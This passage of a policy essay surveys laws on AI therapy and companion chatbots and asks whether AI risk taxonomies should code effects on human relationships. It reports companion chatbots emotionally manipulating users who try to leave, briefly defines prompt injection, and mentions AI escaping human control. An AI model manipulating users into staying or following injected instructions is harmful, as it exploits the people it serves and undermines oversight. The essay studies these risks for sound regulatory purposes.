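Laws on replacing teachers or lawyers with AI seem to be rarer. A 2024 California law, AB 2370, requires each community college course to have a qualified human as its instructor of record, although the instructor may use AI to help teach it. According to Moen, Nevada's law bars schools from using AI as a counsellor, psychologist or social worker. Moen lists no equivalent rule for teachers, so a Nevada school could use AI to teach pupils but not to counsel them.

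In legal services, the main restrictions are the older bans on practising without a licence. The best-known case about AI, however, concerned advertising. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had called its service "the world's first robot lawyer". The order required the company to pay $193,000 and barred it from claiming, without evidence, that the service performed like a human lawyer. Good test results would be enough to satisfy that order, but not to make an AI therapist legal in Illinois.

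### AI companions

Moen counts 12 laws on companion chatbots in 11 states. The laws generally require operators to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for referring suicidal users to crisis services. New York's law took effect in November 2025. California's SB 243 also requires operators to report how they handle such cases, according to StateScoop's *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots*.

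SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, including meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Bots that only do customer service are exempt. Whether the law applies therefore depends partly on an unusual capability, which maths and coding tests don't measure. Most general chatbots can now remember a user and talk warmly, so a definition like this could cover products that aren't marketed as companions.

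California's protections for children go beyond notices. SB 1119, signed in September 2026, limits how long minors may use companion chatbots. It is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) that operators must have safety plans and alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), operators also need independent child safety audits, and a child who suffers actual harm can sue, as can a parent on the child's behalf.

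The alerts change the relationship between parent and child as well as the child's relationship with the AI. A parent may learn of a problem in time to help. But a teenager who expects an alert may stop confiding in the chatbot without confiding in the parent instead. The law is too new for anyone to know which happens more often.

### China's rule on "real interpersonal relationships"

China's interim measures on human-like AI, in force since 15 July 2026, come closest to protecting relationships between people directly. They cover services that imitate a human personality and provide continuous emotional interaction, such as companionship or support. Customer service, question-answering, work assistants and educational tools are exempt unless they also do this. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026),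 providers may not excessively cater to users, induce emotional dependence and harm "users' real interpersonal relationships". Providers also may not make replacing social interaction a goal of the service.

Providers of such systems must tell users that they are talking to AI, remind them again if they seem too dependent, and point out the time after two hours of continuous use. They must let users leave without trying to keep them talking, and contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user expresses suicidal intent. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives. A provider that closes a service must warn users in advance where possible, which might have made the loss of GPT-4o and Soulmate less of a shock for some users.

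Regulators proposed a ban on virtual relatives for elderly people in a draft, but dropped it from the final version. An old man may therefore talk to a simulated daughter. This could comfort him if he has no one, but if he has a real daughter, it could lead her to call less often.

Fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations or refusal to correct them, and up to 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) if a violation harms someone's life or health. A large company could easily afford these fines, but regulators can also order it to stop the service.

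Proving harm to a relationship would be difficult, because even an experiment that finds an average effect can't show which users would have drifted away from their friends anyway. A single flattering answer about a quarrel can make someone less willing to apologise, but it can fall under the exemptions because it is not continuous emotional interaction. Regulators can more easily check for a two-hour reminder than for a damaged marriage, so enforcement may concentrate on the reminders. No study of the measures' effects seems to exist yet.

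### Huntington's case for family law

The law professor Clare Huntington argues that lawmakers should treat companion AI as a new kind of relationship and learn from family law. In Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, Huntington says that disclosure rules address the smaller danger, that people mistake a chatbot for a human, while the larger danger is that people become attached even when they know it is a chatbot. A notice does little to prevent this attachment, much as telling people that advice came from an AI did little to weaken its effect on them.

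The argument is that relationships are not purely private, since the state, through family law, already supports good ones and intervenes in abusive ones, most readily where power is unequal. Power is very unequal with AI companions, on this argument, because the user's real relationship is with the technology company that designs the companion's behaviour. The psychologist Julian De Freitas and colleagues found emotional manipulation, such as "I exist solely for you", in more than a third of 1,200 messages that companion chatbots sent when users tried to say goodbye.

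Huntington wants regulators to ask whether users can leave, whether they know the empathy is simulated, and whether the design guards against coercion and overreliance. China's rule on leaving a conversation would pass the first test, which a crisis hotline notice wouldn't address.

The main objection is that an AI companion is a product, and the law already holds manufacturers responsible for foreseeable harm. A chatbot can't owe anyone the duties of a spouse or parent, and it has no interests for a court to balance against the user's. Huntington accepts that the match is imperfect and does not propose treating chatbots as family members, but wants product liability to take the emotional relationship into account.

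Product liability seems better suited to a case like Adam Raine's, in which a family claims that a product's design led to a death. It offers less to an adult who spends every evening with an AI companion that makes leaving hard, because there may be no injury to sue over. Family law is more helpful in that case because it emphasizes the ability to leave. But it also lets adults stay in many bad relationships and protects children much more strictly, so following it would probably mean light rules for adults. California and China have already put their strictest rules on services for minors.

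Huntington's proposal is about the user and the companion, not the people around them. Family law once gave such people a remedy too, by letting a husband or wife sue a third party for "alienation of affections". Most US states have abolished these claims, partly because they encouraged spiteful lawsuits and treated a spouse's affection like property. A wife who loses her husband's attention to a chatbot would have the same difficulty showing that she had a right to it.

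### Whom the laws protect

Professions have influenced these laws. Associations of psychologists, family therapists and behavioural health providers sponsored California's vetoed therapy bill, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979, according to a second *Bill Analysis* (2026) from the same board. National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025) quotes a description of the Illinois act as protecting both patients and the jobs of "qualified behavioral health providers".

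The Illinois act stops therapists from handing therapeutic conversations to AI, which suggests that legislators valued the contact between therapist and client as well as therapists' exclusive right to practise. A law that protected only that right would presumably let therapists use AI however they liked. But the rule also protects jobs, since without it a clinic could dismiss nine of its ten therapists and have the last one supervise the software. The act's text doesn't show which motive mattered more.

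Utah's law and most AI companion laws mainly protect the user, through notices, privacy rules and help in a crisis. They apply whether or not the user has anyone else to talk to. AB 3030 gives the human relationship a little protection by requiring clinics to explain how to reach a person, but it doesn't ensure that the person is available.

The drawback of the strict bans is clearest where there is no human relationship to protect. An Illinois resident who can't afford a therapist may still confide in a general chatbot, but no company may offer her one built for therapy, even if it would help her more.

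## Should risk taxonomies include effects on relationships?

Lawmakers in Illinois, California and China regulated AI by the role it plays in someone's life without first creating a taxonomy of relationships. They defined each problem as it came up, such as AI therapy or AI companions. This approach leaves gaps. For example, California has rules for messages that a clinic's AI writes to patients, but few rules anywhere cover a chatbot that contradicts somebody's lawyer. A taxonomy might reveal such gaps earlier.

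People could account for AI's effects on relationships in four ways. They could classify AI systems mainly by these effects, add the effects as a second axis beside capability, add relational harm to existing lists of harms, or leave the lists alone and require companies to assess each product.

### Replacing capability

The best argument for replacing capability as the basis for classifying AI systems is that we can learn little from it about who gets hurt. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most harmed people who had not used the AI. The way somebody used the system usually caused the harm, rather than a technical fault. Li and colleagues conclude that capability tests mostly protect users, and that protecting everyone else also requires tests of how people use the system.

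However, many of the victims had no relationship with the user. The most common cause was malicious use, often with deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). To prevent these harms, a regulator has to know which models are capable of making convincing fakes.

A newly trained model also has no relationships, so a regulator with only a relational classification would have no basis for classifying it at release. Even researchers who want more attention to relationships do not propose replacing other classifications. Earp and colleagues would consider the relationship as well as the field of use, and *Alignment Is Not Enough* proposes assessments that work alongside existing risk classifications.

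### Adding a second axis

*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, makes a useful argument for separate axes, although it is about the safety of AI agents rather than relationships. Existing lists of agent risks put "prompt injection" next to "unauthorized access". Prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads, is a cause, and unauthorized access is a possible result. One incident can involve both, so a flat list forces a needless choice between them. *AgentDoG* instead classifies each incident separately by source, failure mode and harm.

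The same reasoning applies to trust. A patient may lose trust in a doctor because of a privacy leak, a false diagnosis or an accurate one, so "lost trust" can apply alongside any of those entries. With a separate axis for effects on relationships, an assessor can record what the AI did and how the relationship changed, without first deciding whether the change was bad.

*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco et al., 2026) comes close to such an axis. It sorts emotional harms partly by who bears them: the user, a social group, a third party or society. It also separates the effects of a single reply from those of long use. For example, one flattering reply can set a user against someone, while months of flattery may change what the user expects of other people. Ifländer and colleagues argue that frameworks built around individuals miss these harms, which fall on people who never chose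 to use the AI. But their taxonomy covers only harms that work through emotion, so it has no obvious place for the case of a patient who calmly concludes that her doctor is no longer the expert.

Each added axis multiplies the number of combinations in a taxonomy. The AI Act's four tiers and four possible positions for the AI make 16 combinations. If trust and dependence can each rise, fall, stay the same or be unknown, there are 256. Most would stay empty, so a usable second axis has to have few categories.

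### Adding a category of relational harm

Adding a category is the easiest change, and there are precedents. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) has a class called "Social or Relational Harm", which includes the loss of family and community bonds. *AgentDoG* also has a category for damage to reputations and social relationships.

A single category for effects on relationships would bring together effects that are now scattered. In *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, Saha, Yu and Wang (2026) reviewed 100 empirical studies of AI and people under 18. In some studies, children went quiet when classmates used AI answers to dismiss them, and parents worried that AI would interrupt family conversation. Saha and colleagues put these effects under behavioural and social development, but they put monitoring that damages trust between teenagers and parents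 under privacy. A school that wanted to know how AI affects families would have to search both categories.

Relational harm needs its own entry, because a phrase inside another entry is easy to overlook. The MIT repository's definition of overreliance mentions weakened social ties. Rowe and colleagues compared that repository with their own taxonomy and marked overreliance as covered by two of their categories, one for addiction and over-reliance and one for mental health crises and self-harm, but neither is about ties between people.

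Some harms would belong in two categories. If a therapist's software leaks a client's confession, it violates the client's privacy and may also end the therapy. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), an earlier version of the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues, acknowledges that harms don't always fit neatly into separate categories. Allowing two labels would solve this, but a harm category would still exclude changes to relationships that are neutral or good.

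### Requiring a relational impact assessment

*Alignment Is Not Enough* models its relational impact assessments on the environmental assessments that builders must complete before large construction projects. Before releasing a conversational AI, a developer would answer questions such as:

- Does it remember users between conversations, keep a consistent persona or mirror their emotions?
- Does it have a name, an avatar or a gendered voice that encourages people to treat it as a partner?
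- Are children, isolated people or people with mental health problems likely to use it?
- What does running it cost the environment?

The answers place the product in one of four tiers, from plain tool to deep bond, and the tier determines the company's obligations.

The paper includes a sample assessment of the companion app Replika as it was before February 2023, when the company removed romantic features without warning and many users grieved. Replika had memory, a customisable avatar and rewards for frequent use, so the assessment places it in the top tier. At that tier, the company would have had to tell users that the product was designed to create attachment, and to give them notice and support before changing its personality. But the assessment was written after the crisis, so it can't show that its questions would have predicted the crisis.

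Assessments have an advantage over taxonomies because they can describe one product in detail without requiring agreement on a list of every possible effect. But these questions concern the user's bond with the AI, so they would miss most of what matters in the clinic. A clinic would need to ask instead who receives what the AI writes, whether that person knows about the AI, and whom the patient can reach if it fails.

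In *The Developing Law of AI*, the legal scholar Kaminski (2023) criticises the wider turn to impact assessments. Regulators who rely on them tend to focus on reducing the harms they can measure. For example, an agency is more likely to lower the error rate of facial recognition than to address the harm of constant surveillance. Regulators also tend to assume that a system needs adjusting, when the better choice may be not to use it. The same criticism applies to effects on relationships, although Kaminski does not make it about them in particular. A clinic could find that reply times and complaints had both fallen without ever checking whether patients still confided in their doctors.

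*Alignment Is Not Enough* states that nobody has a validated instrument for assigning its tiers, and that the line between an instrumental and an emotional relationship isn't sharp. Assessments therefore have the same main difficulty as taxonomies, which is finding categories that different people apply the same way.

### A trial coding of the clinic

The coding scheme below is an invented example of a second axis. No regulator uses it, and nobody has validated it. It codes the four deployments in the imaginary clinic by the AI's position and by how trust, dependence and duties differ from those in the same care without AI. The brackets give the kind of evidence behind each code.

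| Deployment | AI's position | Patient's trust in the doctor | Dependence | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes notes | Helps the doctor (visible in the software) | No clear change (real consultations) | Doctor may come to need it (no direct evidence) | Doctor must check the notes and may need consent to record (law) |
| Drafts replies | Writes in the doctor's name (visible in the software) | May fall if patients find out, especially for apologies (imagined messages from a friend) | Doctor may come to need it (no direct evidence) | Doctor answers for the reply; California requires a notice unless a clinician has reviewed it (law) |
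| Gives a second opinion | Advises the patient separately (patient's account) | Rises or falls, partly depending on whether the AI agrees (interviews) | A minority of patients skip a visit (self-report) | Doctor's duties stay the same; the AI company owes far less (law) |
| Answers alone | Takes the doctor's place for that question (visible in the software) | Unknown (no direct evidence) | Patient needs the AI and its supplier (reasoning) | California requires a notice; who answers for a mistake is less clear (law) |

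The position codes are easy to assign. Someone with access to the clinic's software could fill in three of them in an afternoon, but would have to ask patients about the fourth. The other codes have much weaker evidence behind them. Only one of the four trust codes is based on real consultations, and the dependence codes are mostly guesses.

The scheme needs separate codes for "unknown" and "no change", because a busy manager will read a blank as good news. In Kaminski's example from nuclear power, regulators assumed that solid waste would stay where they buried it, although they knew they hadn't established this. The rock turned out to have fractures that let water through, and water can carry plutonium.

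The code for drafted replies also depends on whether doctors read the drafts. If the clinic's logs show that doctors send most drafts within two seconds of opening them, the doctors aren't reading those drafts, and the correct code is "answers alone". The clinic would therefore have to recheck its codes after the software had been in use for a while.

### Would two coders agree?

If two people code the same deployment differently, the scheme is recording their opinions. The simplest test is to have two coders work separately and count how often they match. But coders who use one code most of the time will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

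κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each code. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders judge whether patients' trust falls in 100 deployments:

| | Second coder: falls | Second coder: doesn't fall |
|---|---|---|
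| First coder: falls | 20 | 10 |
| First coder: doesn't fall | 10 | 60 |

The two raters agree on 80 of the 100 deployments, so observed agreement (p_o) is 0.80. Each says "falls" 30% of the time. By chance they would both say "falls" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases and "doesn't fall" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so expected agreement (p_e) is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which is much lower than the raw agreement of 0.80.

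Now suppose each coder says "falls" for only ten deployments, and never for the same one. They still agree on 80 of the 100, but p_e rises to 0.82 and kappa drops to about −0.11. All 80 are deployments for which neither coder said "falls". This could easily happen with relational effects, if most deployments have little effect on trust.

*Alignment Is Not Enough* has this problem. Its two coders judged whether seven governance frameworks covered five topics, and agreed on 91% of the 35 judgements, but the paper doesn't report kappa. Since it found that the frameworks hardly covered relationships, "absent" may have been the usual answer for several topics. If each coder had chosen it 90% of the time, kappa would be only 0.5. Also, no second coder seems to have checked the tier given to Replika.

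High agreement on a scheme with several axes seems possible. In *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), pairs of experts labelled 2,285 AI incidents by risk level, domain and cause, and reached a kappa of 0.74. The experts started from labels suggested by a language model, which may have biased both members of a pair towards the same answer. A model later trained on the finished labels matched them 94% of the time on whether the problem arose before or after release, but only 54% on the level of risk. The model could have scored well on timing by nearly always choosing "after", but the gap is also consistent with facts being easier to code than judgements. In the clinic, coders would probably agree about the AI's position but disagree about trust.

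Nguyen and colleagues used a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which allows the number of coders to vary. Alpha was at least 0.60 for 34 of the 36 codes they could check. All five coders co-wrote the paper and had practised together on five conversations, so strangers with only the codebook might agree less.

A fair test of a relational scheme would therefore use outsiders as coders, including patients and clinicians, and report kappa separately for each column. For trust, it should use weighted kappa, which counts "rises" against "falls" as a bigger disagreement than "rises" against "no change". Cases that a coder marks "unknown" would need separate treatment, since "unknown" doesn't fit on the scale from "falls" to "rises".

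### What a class has to do besides being consistent

A class belongs in a risk taxonomy only if it helps to predict harm or calls for a different safeguard. Agreement between coders is not enough, because two coders could agree perfectly about something irrelevant to risk, such as the colour of every app's logo.

Researchers could test the classification's predictive value by coding deployments early for their effects on relationships, then checking later whether those codes predict missed follow-ups, complaints or patients changing doctors better than capability and field of use do. The coders must not know the outcomes, or they will record falling trust wherever someone complained.

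The companion conversations that Nguyen and colleagues coded give a rough idea of what a useful class looks like. Users shared private matters with the AI 608 times, which coincided with harm 26 times (about 4 per 100). They let the AI judge their feelings only 87 times, but this coincided with harm 20 times (about 23 per 100). Deference looks like a better warning sign than disclosure. But the harms came from just 12 people, the counts may include the same moment more than once, and harm may have led to deference. If the difference held up in a larger study, a company would have a reason to treat the two behaviours differently.

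In the clinic, AI systems already need different safeguards depending on their position relative to the doctor and patient. An AI that takes notes needs consent to record, doctors need time to read the replies an AI drafts, and patients need a quick way to reach a human when an AI answers them alone. When patients seek a second opinion from an AI, the clinic can do little except ask whether they have consulted one.

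The trust codes would be useful if they changed this list. For example, if drafted replies weaken trust mainly when they apologise, doctors could write the apologies themselves and leave appointment reminders to the AI. Classifying by position alone wouldn't lead to that rule. A code that never changes a decision should be removed from the scheme.

Someone also has to check that the safeguards work. Saha and colleagues found that for most risks to young people, safeguards had only been proposed. Few safeguards had been built, fewer had been evaluated, and the evaluations often measured technical performance instead of protection from harm.

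The relational scheme also has to improve on the simplest alternative, which takes a minute to fill in and records only who uses the AI and whether a professional reviews the output. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) describes a complaint by Abercrombie and colleagues that many taxonomies suit researchers and policymakers better than the wider public. In a clinic, a practice manager would fill in the form and wouldn't spend an hour on each tool.

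### One model in thousands of relationships

Published criticism supports some of the objections to a relational scheme. Where no source is named below, the argument is original and untested.

Critics could say that a model used by a billion people affects too many relationships to classify. Kaminski similarly argues that no single law of AI will cover tasks as different as diagnosing disease, driving a car and predicting grades. Li and colleagues conclude that AI governance has to be specific to each application.

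To divide the work, the developer reports what the model can do, and the clinic reports how it uses the model. If 500 clinics use the same drafting tool in much the same way, they can share one entry and record only their differences, such as whether doctors read the drafts.

This works less well when a patient asks a chatbot for a second opinion at home, because no clinic installed the chatbot and the company that runs it sees only the patient's side. The best available substitute is to survey patients and classify the kind of use instead of the product.

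### Effects that come late or vary by culture

A regulator can test a model for dangerous knowledge before release, but can't test whether patients will trust their doctors less a year later. Incident databases won't reliably record such a change either. Li and colleagues point out that both databases they used define an incident as a single event, so they rarely include harm that builds up slowly.

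Medicine regulators have the same problem with rare side effects, so they keep collecting reports after approval. Kaminski lists monitoring after release and conditional licences among the tools that AI regulation has neglected. A relational code could similarly start as a prediction from the AI's position and change once the clinic had surveyed its patients. The supplier may have replaced the model by then, but the old results would often remain useful because the tool would still be used for drafting.

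Cultural differences are a harder problem. *Alignment Is Not Enough* concedes that relational norms vary and that its tiers may need adjusting outside the West. In some families, relatives expect to hear a diagnosis with the patient, or even before. An AI that sends the whole family a summary might suit these families but betray a patient's trust elsewhere.

Coders can record what people in a relationship expect before recording what changed, and they should come from the place they are coding. This makes results from different countries harder to compare, because "trust fell" might mean that someone revealed a secret in one country and that someone neglected a courtesy in another.

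### When trust ought to fall

Some losses of trust are justified, as when a patient trusts a doctor less because AI finds tumours that the doctor misses. A taxonomy that classed every loss of trust as harm would include cases where the patient's confidence had been misplaced. It would also reward clinics for hiding their use of AI.

Risk taxonomies should record trust and trustworthiness separately. This is fairly simple for skill, because researchers can compare how accurate patients think a doctor is with how accurate the doctor actually is. If patients' trust falls towards the doctor's actual accuracy, they are better informed, but if it falls below that, they may ignore good advice.

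An AI system's accuracy can't settle whether a patient should still expect the doctor to care. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) describes trust as a relationship that carries obligations, including honesty and responsiveness. It criticizes the use of many AI systems where people have little choice, because vulnerable people are then expected to trust without any commitment from those with power. This suggests asking what a clinic has promised patients about its AI, and whether it has kept that promise, before asking how much they trust it. Patients may still trust a clinic because they haven't noticed that it broke its promise, and the clinic shouldn't get credit for that.

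### Professional monopolies and people without access

Professional associations have sponsored bills on AI therapy and clinical AI, and they would want a say in a relational taxonomy too. If its codes count every replaced professional as a loss, doctors, lawyers and therapists will have an official reason to keep out cheaper competitors. Those harmed will include people who could never afford a professional.

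A scheme can reduce this danger by recording whom else the person could have asked. A chatbot that answers a medical question for someone without a doctor displaces nobody, so the scheme should code that case differently from one in which someone cancels a doctor's appointment because of a chatbot's answer.

Who writes the codes also matters. Kaminski contrasts two models of risk regulation. In one, companies manage risks internally. The other follows American environmental law, with public transparency and participation. The second fits better here, provided that the public includes people who have no lawyer or therapist, not just satisfied clients.

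A relational code should lead first to mild measures, such as disclosure or monitoring. Saha and colleagues found in their review that young people's dependence on AI companions was often linked to loneliness, low mood or unmet emotional needs. They warn that restricting access alone may not address these causes.

These measures don't remove the danger entirely. Professionals know more about their work than anyone else on a panel, and outsiders find it hard to tell a warning about patients' safety from an attempt to protect fees.

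### Relationships that improve

A list of harms leaves out any benefits AI has for relationships. Jimmy, whom Wan and Hwang interviewed, said he was dating his girlfriend thanks to AI. He had trouble picking up on hints, so he kept asking the AI what to do next. Most participants who saw little effect on their relationships still wanted to keep using AI, partly because they thought it stopped things from getting worse.

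Harm codes can even classify a benefit as a harm. In one conversation that Nguyen and colleagues studied, a woman felt bad after talking to her AI companion because she realised she shouldn't have mocked her boyfriend's interests. The researchers discuss her feelings among the negative emotions, which they count as a relational harm, but her boyfriend might see the conversation as beneficial. In another case, a chatbot encouraged a distressed woman to see a therapist, and she became more upset because she couldn't afford one. The advice was sensible even though it upset her, so neither "harm" nor "benefit" describes the exchange well.

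This is a strong reason to prefer a second axis to a harm category. An axis can record a rise as easily as a fall, and can do so separately for each person, so that one person's gain doesn't cancel out the other's loss. Someone still has to judge which matters more, but at least they will do so openly, whereas Kaminski warns that risk regulation often hides such judgements in technical decisions.

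### Weapons, coups and loss of control

The most serious objection to including effects on relationships is that the worst risks depend on what a system can do. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* gives the efficient design of biochemical weapons and AI-assisted coups as examples of risks that safety researchers study. A model that helps someone make a pathogen endangers people the user will never meet, so classifying the model by its effects on relationships would add nothing to the risk assessment. The same is mostly true of an AI that escapes human control.

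Coups are a partial exception. A leader who wants to seize power illegally has usually needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. If AI could do their work, the leader would depend on them less. This change in dependence between people is dangerous, but a regulator would still have to start by asking whether the AI can do the work.

For risks like these, capability should stay the main basis for classification. A relational axis would do harm if it took time away from tests for dangerous capabilities, or if a company offered a good relational record as evidence that its model was safe. The first problem is manageable because the specialists who test a model for weapons knowledge are not the people who would survey a clinic's patients. To prevent the second, regulators should not let a good result on one axis offset a bad result on the other.
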